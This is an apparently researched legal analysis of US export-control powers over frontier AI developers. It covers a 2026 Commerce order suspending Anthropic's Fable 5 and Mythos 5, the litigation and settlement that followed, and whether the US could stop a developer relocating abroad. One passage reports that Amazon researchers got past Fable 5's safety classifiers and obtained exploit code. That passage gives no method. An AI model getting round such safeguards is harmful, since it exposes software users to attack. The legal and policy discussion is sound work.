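DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the same truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a matching concession from Beijing, which would leave its own restrictions on those entities suspended for another two months. If BIS takes no further action, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again in January without a new proposal or comment period.

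### A London company run from San Francisco

Suppose a developer called Aldgate is incorporated in London, but its chief executive and senior managers work in San Francisco. Six Delaware investment funds together own 70% of it, and none owns more than 15%. Its chips are in a data centre in Texas.

Aldgate is British under the Barcelona Traction test, so Britain would be the country entitled to bring a claim if a foreign government seized its property. Its nerve center is in California. US federal courts would treat it as a citizen of both Britain and California, because their jurisdiction statute counts both a company's place of incorporation and its principal place of business. A German court using the real seat test would also look to California. Aldgate is American by ownership, so it would have to obey the US embargo on Cuba.

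Aldgate is a foreign person under the EAR because it was formed in London, though its San Francisco office is also a US person. Under the chip rules, its headquarters are almost certainly in the United States. It probably has no ultimate parent, since none of the funds owns close to half of it. The Affiliates Rule is not in force, and would not affect Aldgate if it were, because none of the funds is on a restricted list. The chips are subject to the EAR because they are in Texas, regardless of Aldgate's nationality.

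Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Change to Aldgate | What flips | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in Delaware | It is a US person everywhere and no longer a foreign person | US headquarters |
| Senior managers move to London | Headquarters become British | The remaining San Francisco office is still a US person |
| Senior managers move to Shanghai | Headquarters become Chinese, so advanced chips for it need a licence anywhere outside the United States | It is still incorporated in London |
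| A Shenzhen company buys 60% | It has a Chinese ultimate parent, with the same effect on chips | Its own headquarters are still in San Francisco |
| Two Entity List companies buy 30% each | Nothing now, but the Affiliates Rule would apply if it returned | It probably still has no ultimate parent |
| The chips go to Norway | The shipment is an export | Every test of Aldgate's nationality |

Moving to London would restrict Aldgate's chip purchases the least, because Britain is not under a US arms embargo. Aldgate could still receive chips in most allied countries, but in places such as Malaysia it would lose the exemption for US-headquartered buyers.

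After the sale to the Shenzhen company, Aldgate would need a licence to receive an advanced chip in Norway but not in Texas. BIS confirmed in its 2023 answers that its "worldwide" controls do not cover shipments into the United States, because these are neither exports nor reexports. Sales within the country are not exports either. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment could try to block the Shenzhen company's purchase, but that power is separate from export control.

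The table also shows why one buyer with 60% can matter more under the headquarters test than two with 30% each. That test requires a parent company, and there may not be one if two equal minority shareholders have no agreement between them. The Affiliates Rule adds their shares together, but it applies only if the owners are listed. The Shenzhen company would trigger the headquarters test whether or not it was on a list.

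### Why subsidiaries come out differently

Whether a company is a US person under US export law depends on where the company itself was formed. A Delaware subsidiary of a London company is therefore a US person wherever it acts, while a London subsidiary of a Delaware company is not one outside the United States, even if the two do the same work for the same owners. The headquarters test also depends on a company's ultimate parent, which is British for the Delaware subsidiary and American for the London one. A subsidiary does not change its parent's nationality under this test, so a London company does not become Chinese because it owns a subsidiary in Shenzhen.

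The United States has tried to regulate foreign subsidiaries through their American owners. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its export controls to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, cited the controls when it refused to deliver equipment to a French buyer. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, because it was a Dutch company and the United States had no good basis in international law for regulating the sale. The administration lifted the controls that November.

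The US Supreme Court applied the same reasoning that year to the US subsidiary of a Japanese company. Sumitomo's wholly owned New York subsidiary claimed a treaty right that allowed Japanese companies in the United States to choose their own executives. The court held that the subsidiary could not use that right because it was formed in New York and was therefore an American company.

The direction of ownership therefore matters for a developer that wants to leave. If it transfers work to a new London subsidiary, the rules on US persons do not cover the subsidiary, but they still cover the Delaware parent, which may break them by directing or approving work that it could not legally do itself. If the developer instead puts a London parent above the Delaware company, the Delaware company remains a US person and still holds the weights. BIS could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received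 without establishing authority over the parent.

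## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was the first US export order on a finished AI model. It lasted eighteen days and ended in a negotiated settlement before any court ruled on its legality. It is still the best evidence of how the US government would use export law against a frontier developer, wherever that developer is headquartered.

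### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this system and ruled out reading the section on it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

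That disclaimer did not protect Anthropic from export law. It limits only what the section on frontier models authorises, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other statutes. The Commerce Department could not require a licence for a model under the executive order, but it could still do so under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into the 60 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon got around the classifiers and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could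 exploit one.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Rozenshtein relays a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, who said Anthropic had refused to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026) that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

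Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. According to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

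Formally, the order required Anthropic to seek permission, not to shut anything down. Anthropic could apply for licences through the Commerce Department's usual online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But a company with hundreds of millions of users can't apply for a licence for each of them over a weekend.

### Who lost access

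Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Lutnick used the slightly narrower legal term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders, so staff with green cards could lawfully have kept working with the models in San Francisco. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

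Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans in the United States therefore lost access, even though the order did not restrict their use. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting Commerce officials almost immediately. Over the first weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

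Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic's foreign staff could then work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for the more heavily protected model. The government was evidently more comfortable with approved users having a dangerous model than with a safer one being on general sale.

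A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with competitors on a common security standard.

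Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

The settlement is conditional, and Commerce can reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a clause quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. The law firm, which represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Early access for the government, which the executive order had made voluntary four weeks earlier, had become one of the conditions for selling the model abroad. In September, Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the government asked (*Lutnick*, 2026).

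### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It tells the department to control these technologies and allows interim controls. The statute's example of an interim control is informing a person that they need a licence, and Congress therefore expected the department to use letters for this purpose. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never done so before.

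However, the power applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process set out in the same section, which includes public notice and a chance to comment. In a letter signed on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

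Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. The comparison is fair for is-informed letters in general, but less convincing for section 4817, where it takes the work of several agencies to bring a technology within the power.

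The department might rely on a November 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on possible emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. However, BIS listed these only as candidates, in categories broad enough to cover spam filters.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for, and that the department had never treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control list entry with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities worried the government.

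### The military-intelligence rule

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military-intelligence use in China or other countries of concern. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Anthropic's models, naming China and Russia. According to a letter from the Office of Sen. Wyden, the first Trump administration introduced the underlying controls in January 2021.

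This ground fits the order better because the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. BIS has to show only that a model sent to Toronto might reach Chinese intelligence, not that the buyer there works for it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. The government's broader case, as the export lawyer Loveless (2026) puts it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

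The order's weakness is its breadth. The rule names a limited set of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in every country, whatever the intended use. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The facts were also in dispute. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, Chinese intelligence would have gained nothing from that bypass. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but anyone with access to those models could check the result.

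The government could reply that it was worried about more serious flaws than those, since even one trivial bypass might suggest that worse ones would follow. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. Kessler told the hearing that the decision rested on a risk evaluation, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, although strong filters can still leave an unacceptable risk if the capabilities they block are dangerous enough.

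The military-intelligence rule therefore gives the government a good argument for controlling the weights of Mythos 5, but a much weaker one for cutting off a Danish accountant who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets. Like the emerging-technology power, the rule covers only exports, reexports and transfers. For most users, nothing that export law had previously recognised as an item left Anthropic's servers.

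### Whether using a model online is an export

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that using software on someone else's server is not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 likewise received the model's answers but not its weights.

Companies relied on those opinions when building their cloud businesses, and Mayer Brown noted on 30 June that BIS still had them on its website. BIS can revise an advisory opinion, but any new interpretation still has to fit the definitions in the regulations.

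Those definitions don't fit remote access well. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which usually means a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting something. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If a model counts as a running program, letting a foreigner in California use it looks even less like an export.

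The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, the government could argue that access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review objects that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS has never treated that possibility as a release. Distillation might justify controls on customers who send millions of suspicious queries, but an ordinary subscriber's use hardly resembles it.

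Rozenshtein raises a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer, not the model itself. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone in another country, that text may be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool, and it does cross the border. This theory avoids the argument about access, but it would cover only dangerous answers. To justify a blanket ban, the department would have to show that the filters were too weak to stop those answers. Lutnick also applied the licence requirement to the models themselves, not to particular outputs.

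The access theory could also give Anthropic a defense. The EAR exclude published information, and a paid subscription can count as publication if anyone can buy it. If answering prompts did release Fable 5's technology, Anthropic had already made that technology available to the general public for three days, and could argue that it was no longer subject to the EAR. The argument would fail if Anthropic's terms of use restricted what customers could pass on, and it would not cover Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion a "plausible out" for the company.

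In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreign users' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick lifted the order. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the House thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

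On balance, the government had a sound claim to authority over copies of the weights and over foreign employees who could open them, but its claim over customers was doubtful. Anthropic's commercial loss came almost entirely from the restrictions on customers. A company that wants to leave the country, however, can't relocate without sending its weights abroad, and the government's authority is clearest over that transfer.

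### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that the company's development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

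According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion claimed that this protection covered the models and their answers. The problem with this argument was that Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which contains no such exception.

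Legion dropped the case after it regained access, so the case ended without a final judgment on whether the order was legal. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports the dismissal.

Legion would have had a hard time in court even with good arguments. People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down an arbitrary or poorly reasoned decision, but ECRA exempts the department's export control work from that part of the act.

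A court can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their statutory powers. The second kind of claim seldom succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a suit by Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Esquel argued that the statute did not allow BIS to list companies for human rights abuses. The court refused to suspend the listing because Esquel probably couldn't show, as it needed to, that BIS had broken a clear and mandatory limit.

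That precedent bound the judge who had Legion's case. Under it, Legion would have had to show that the department's reading of the regulations was plainly impossible, not just that online access isn't an export on the best reading. A new interpretation of a vague word like "release" may well survive that test. Legion's stronger argument was probably the missing identification process under section 4817, since the statute is fairly explicit about it, but the government could have relied instead on the military-intelligence rule.

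A company can also defy an order and contest it when the government seeks a penalty. Few executives would do this, because a wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An order can therefore secure compliance for as long as the government needs it, even if its legal basis is weak.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Accounts differ on whether the company had a choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrote that the administration had "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

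The evidence suggests that the government requested OpenAI's staged release rather than ordering it. Mayer Brown quotes the developer's announcement without naming the company. The announcement describes a staged release "at the government's request" after the company had shown officials what the models could do. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Nobody has produced a letter to OpenAI like the one Anthropic received, and Graylin and Rosenwasser cite none.

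OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse, however. Two weeks earlier the government had asked Anthropic to pause a release and, by the administration's account, had responded to a refusal with an export order. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After June, the government could achieve much of what a licensing system would by threatening to send a letter, even though the executive order expressly did not create such a system.

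### If Anthropic had been in London

Both legal grounds depend on whether the model is subject to the EAR and whether someone exports, reexports or transfers it, not on where the developer has its headquarters. Moving Anthropic's head office to London would therefore have changed little unless the weights had moved too, and even then the result would have depended on where Anthropic had trained them.

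| Transaction while the order was in force | Weights and servers in the US | US-trained weights on British servers | Model trained in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights to a new data centre in Norway | Export, needs a licence | Reexport, needs a licence | Probably outside the EAR |
| Opening the weights to a British engineer in London | Export, needs a licence | Probably no licence if the engineer already works there | Probably outside the EAR |
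| Answering a prompt from a customer in France | Disputed | Disputed, with a weaker case for BIS | Probably outside the EAR |

The order would have applied equally to a London company that kept its weights and servers in the United States, and would have harmed it more. Managers and researchers in London would have needed a licence to receive the weights, even if they were US citizens, because sending the weights to Britain is an export regardless of the recipient's nationality.

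If the company had also been incorporated in England, it would have been a foreign person, and its American subsidiary could not have released the model's technology to it without permission. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so it did not have this problem and could lawfully have kept its American staff working on both models throughout. The exemption of 26 June would not clearly have helped an English parent, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees and the organisations on the government's list. The parent would have needed to be on that list to work with its own product.

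A model that Anthropic had trained in the United States would still have been of US origin even if its weights and servers were both in Britain. The order covered reexports and in-country transfers, so the company would have needed a licence to send the weights to Norway or hand them to another British firm. It could probably have kept running the copy it already had, because keeping a file on a server is not a reexport and British employees of a British company would not have been new recipients.

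Its customers would also have had a stronger legal position. To stop a Londoner from using the service, BIS would have had to argue that a prompt sent from one part of Britain to another was a transfer of American technology. It is doubtful that online access is an export even when the server is in Virginia, and the claim is weaker when the server, the company and the user are all in the same foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act could change this, because it would apply to items subject to the EAR, which would still include the weights.

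All this assumes that the company had copied the weights to Britain before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. After that, sending them there would have required a licence. The US government can close this route with just a letter, so a developer would have to copy its weights abroad before any dispute with the government began.

A model that the company had trained from scratch in Britain would have been the hardest for Lutnick to restrict. The military-intelligence rule covers only items subject to the EAR, and the emerging-technology power also works through those regulations. In June, the department could still have cited the AI Diffusion Rule, which was unenforced but not yet formally removed, and which covered the largest closed models trained abroad on advanced chips under US jurisdiction. Using it would have meant reviving a rule that Lutnick's department had publicly abandoned. Morrison Foerster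 dates the formal removal of the rule's entry for model weights to 19 November 2026, and since then the department would have to issue a new rule to restrict a model on that basis.

A London company would also have had fewer ways to challenge the order in an American court. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. ECRA already rules out most ordinary challenges to export decisions, so a constitutional claim is one of the few a developer has left. A company that had moved everything to London would probably have given up the most promising constitutional claim, which is the one under the First Amendment.

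## Whether the US government could and would stop a departure

In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that a frontier developer probably couldn't leave the United States if the government objected. The company would have to move its chips, model weights, staff and money abroad to end the government's leverage over it. Without asking Congress, the president could use the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to stop the chips from leaving, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop the money and weights. The company couldn't hide a move of that size, and Woodruff expects officials, Congress and the public to support blocking it.

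The legal part of this argument is stronger than the political part, and both are more convincing for a sudden departure than for a slow one.

### What the company would have to take

The US government would still have leverage over an AI company that moved to Europe but kept renting American data centres. One reader of the essay had objected that a company could make such a move, because developers don't necessarily run their own data centres.

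Another reader gave the example of Mistral, a French developer founded by former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind. It hires from American laboratories and buys American chips, and the US government has not objected. Woodruff accepts that staff can move abroad, but not that they can bring the intellectual property, the money or enough chips. Woodruff also expects officials to react more strongly to a mass exodus than to a few departures. Mistral's record fits this view, since it is a successful company but has not caught up with the American leaders.

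A company that moved to London would lose its American investors only if the US government forbade them to invest in it. US law restricts some investment in Chinese AI companies, but Americans can ordinarily buy shares in a British one. A third reader thought finance alone would prevent a departure, because American venture capital came to about $340 billion in 2025 and Europe's to only $58 billion. That would follow only if American investors stopped funding the company once it moved.

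Woodruff makes one exception, for a company already far ahead of its rivals. But as another reader pointed out, a company with technology that powerful would have developed it in the United States, and the government could send marines to take the servers. To benefit from the exception, the company would have to leave before officials understood how powerful its technology was.

### New licence requirements and letters

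A developer can usually send its model weights and chips to Britain without a licence. Woodruff writes that moving the intellectual property "would be illegal", but that is not true of model weights today. The government would have to impose a new control to make the move illegal.

BIS could publish a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips or weights to any country. It could do this without an emergency or a public comment period, and the rule could take effect on the day of publication. But the rule would apply to every exporter, so a licence requirement for Britain would also delay the data centres that Microsoft, Google and Amazon want to build there, unless BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

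A letter to one company avoids this problem and works even faster. The June letter took effect on the evening Anthropic received it. But BIS has to connect a letter to a risk that the regulations recognise, and a move to London fits those risks poorly. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, BIS normally uses such letters to require licences for dealings with specific parties that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. A developer's own London office is not a weapons programme, so BIS would have to argue that Chinese or Russian intelligence could steal the weights more easily in London, or fall back on the disputed emerging-technology power that it used in June.

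On the other hand, a letter against a departure would restrict the export of model weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control. The company could lose even if it had the better argument about London, because courts review export orders very narrowly, and it would have to obey the letter while it challenged it.

BIS could also write to the company's suppliers. Woodruff notes that cloud providers, banks, shipping companies and advisers would face legal trouble if they helped with a forbidden move. A developer that rents its chips from Amazon could not move them abroad without Amazon's help.

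Export law cannot stop an engineer from boarding a plane or a bank from sending cash. It also has little effect on model weights that are already abroad and stay there. For items it does cover, the civil penalty for each violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company that illegally shipped $10 billion of chips could owe $20 billion, and the managers responsible could go to prison.

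### Blocking transactions under IEEPA

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA, 1977) would let the president target the company's money. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then forbid, block or compel dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

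Suppose a Delaware developer agrees to transfer its patents and bank deposits to a new English parent. The president can forbid the transfer because the English company has an interest in the property. The president can also stop the developer's bank from paying a landlord in London. The act doesn't ordinarily apply if the developer pays a Californian landlord for an office in San Francisco, because no foreigner has an interest in the payment.

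Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) note in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress, that globalisation has eroded the Act's requirement of a foreign interest, because most transactions now involve one. Courts have also read "interest" broadly. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief, an Illinois charity, because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. The government might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give it the same power over everything the developer owns. No court has decided whether a small foreign shareholding in a large American company would give it that power.

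A full freeze stops all of an organisation's domestic operations and makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly do business with it, as the federal appeals court in San Francisco explained in a 2012 case about an Oregon charity, Al Haramain. In four years, the Treasury had given the charity only one document explaining its decision. The judges held that this violated the charity's right to due process, but they left the freeze in place because better notice would probably not have changed the result. An AI developer with thousands of employees to pay couldn't wait four years for a ruling like that.

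But a freeze would also ruin the company the government was trying to keep and cut off its American customers. A president would more likely forbid particular transfers to foreign companies and let the company keep operating.

The president could declare the emergency and sign the order on the same day. The act requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately, but not to get its consent. If the president objects, Congress can end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies under the act by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force.

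The requirement of a foreign threat could be awkward for the government, since a company that leaves because it dislikes American regulation is a domestic problem, at least at first. The government would probably describe the threat as China obtaining American AI through a less secure country. In 2023, President Biden declared an emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies and used it to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Woodruff treats such investment controls as a precedent. A developer moving to London could reply that Britain isn't China and that the act requires a new declaration for a new threat. Judges rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists, so this argument would be more useful in Congress than in court.

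A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, the same maximum as under export control law. The civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction.

### What IEEPA does not cover

The president can't use IEEPA to stop employees from buying plane tickets and flying to London, because Congress excluded transactions "ordinarily incident to travel" from the act. The act also doesn't allow the government to confiscate a departing company's property. It permits confiscation only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

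The exemption for information is the most important one for an AI company. The president may not regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly, whatever their format. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exemption to block most of the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The administration argued that it was only restricting business deals between companies. The judges said the restrictions would stop Americans from exchanging videos and so indirectly regulated informational materials.

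A departing developer could argue that a file of model weights is information too, but the argument probably wouldn't succeed for long, because the exemption doesn't cover materials controlled under certain export laws. Casey and colleagues cite a case in which a court upheld regulations that deny the exemption to export-controlled software. They also describe a 2011 decision in which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of a man who marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian organisations.

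The weights are not currently on the control list, so the exemption might protect them. If BIS put them back on the list, the exemption probably wouldn't. The developer's one remaining argument would be a technical one, that the exception to it refers to a 1979 export law that Congress mostly repealed in 2018. A court would probably apply the exception to the controls that replaced that law. In any case, BIS could then stop the weights from leaving without IEEPA, and the president could use IEEPA for the money and the corporate transfers.

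### The 2026 tariff ruling

In February 2026 six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. The government argued that the president's power to "regulate" importation included tariffs. The six justices answered that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress had never used the word "regulate" to hand over its power to tax.

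Woodruff is mostly right that the ruling is irrelevant to a departure because a ban on moving assets is not a tax. The act expressly lets the president "prohibit" transfers and exports, and the majority cited prohibiting transactions as an example of what it allows. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, the dissent noted that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a country.

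The ruling could still help a company. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress before it uses a law for something new and very important. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws. No president appears to have used IEEPA to keep an American company from moving abroad, so the company could argue that this use is also new and important. But those justices were especially concerned about Congress's power to tax, and accepted that Congress may want to give the president more flexibility in foreign affairs. The doctrine would probably not protect a company from an order forbidding a specific transfer to a foreign parent, though it might help against an order to keep a whole business in the country indefinitely.

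### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology or data.

Putting a company under a new London parent does not automatically trigger a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Under Treasury regulations, a company formed abroad isn't a foreign entity if it can show that Americans ultimately own most of its equity. If a developer's mostly American shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the London parent, there may be no foreign buyer for CFIUS to review, but a Gulf government's investment fund that bought 60% of the parent would be one.

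The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The committee can impose temporary restrictions in the meantime, and the president can also undo a completed deal. Courts can't review the president's security findings, although the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that a company has a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The fine for breaking the committee's conditions can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

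CFIUS has no power over a developer that opens a laboratory in London, hires staff there and sends its new subsidiary a copy of the weights, because nobody has bought an American business.

The government's review of foreign investments can lead companies to promise to stay in the United States. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump let the purchase go ahead that June, after the companies gave the government a "golden share" with veto rights. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad. A president could demand similar terms from an AI developer seeking approval for a large foreign investment.

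### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Pentagon might order a year of access to a developer's models, or reserve part of a data centre that the developer rents. The developer couldn't then remove the servers until it had met the order.

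This would delay a departure and make it more expensive, but the act gives the government no power to forbid one. The act is also hard to enforce against a foreign company with no business in the United States. A company usually has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order. The maximum criminal penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, far less than the penalties for breaking export law.

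The act once also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. This is why Woodruff thinks it would be much easier to keep an AI company in the country than to nationalise it.

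The Defense Production Act's remaining powers are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives their expiry date as 30 September 2026. They were probably extended, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of September's stopgap funding law (2026) included an extension, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that President Trump was using the act in October to increase fuel production. The extension probably lasts only until 11 December, like the funding and the other extensions in the draft. When the act lapsed in late 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. CFIUS would continue to operate during a lapse, because its section of the act is permanent.

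### Whether model weights are speech

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export encryption software, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this requirement because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one that his source code was speech. The majority found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and too few deadlines, so it was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The decision is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that happened.

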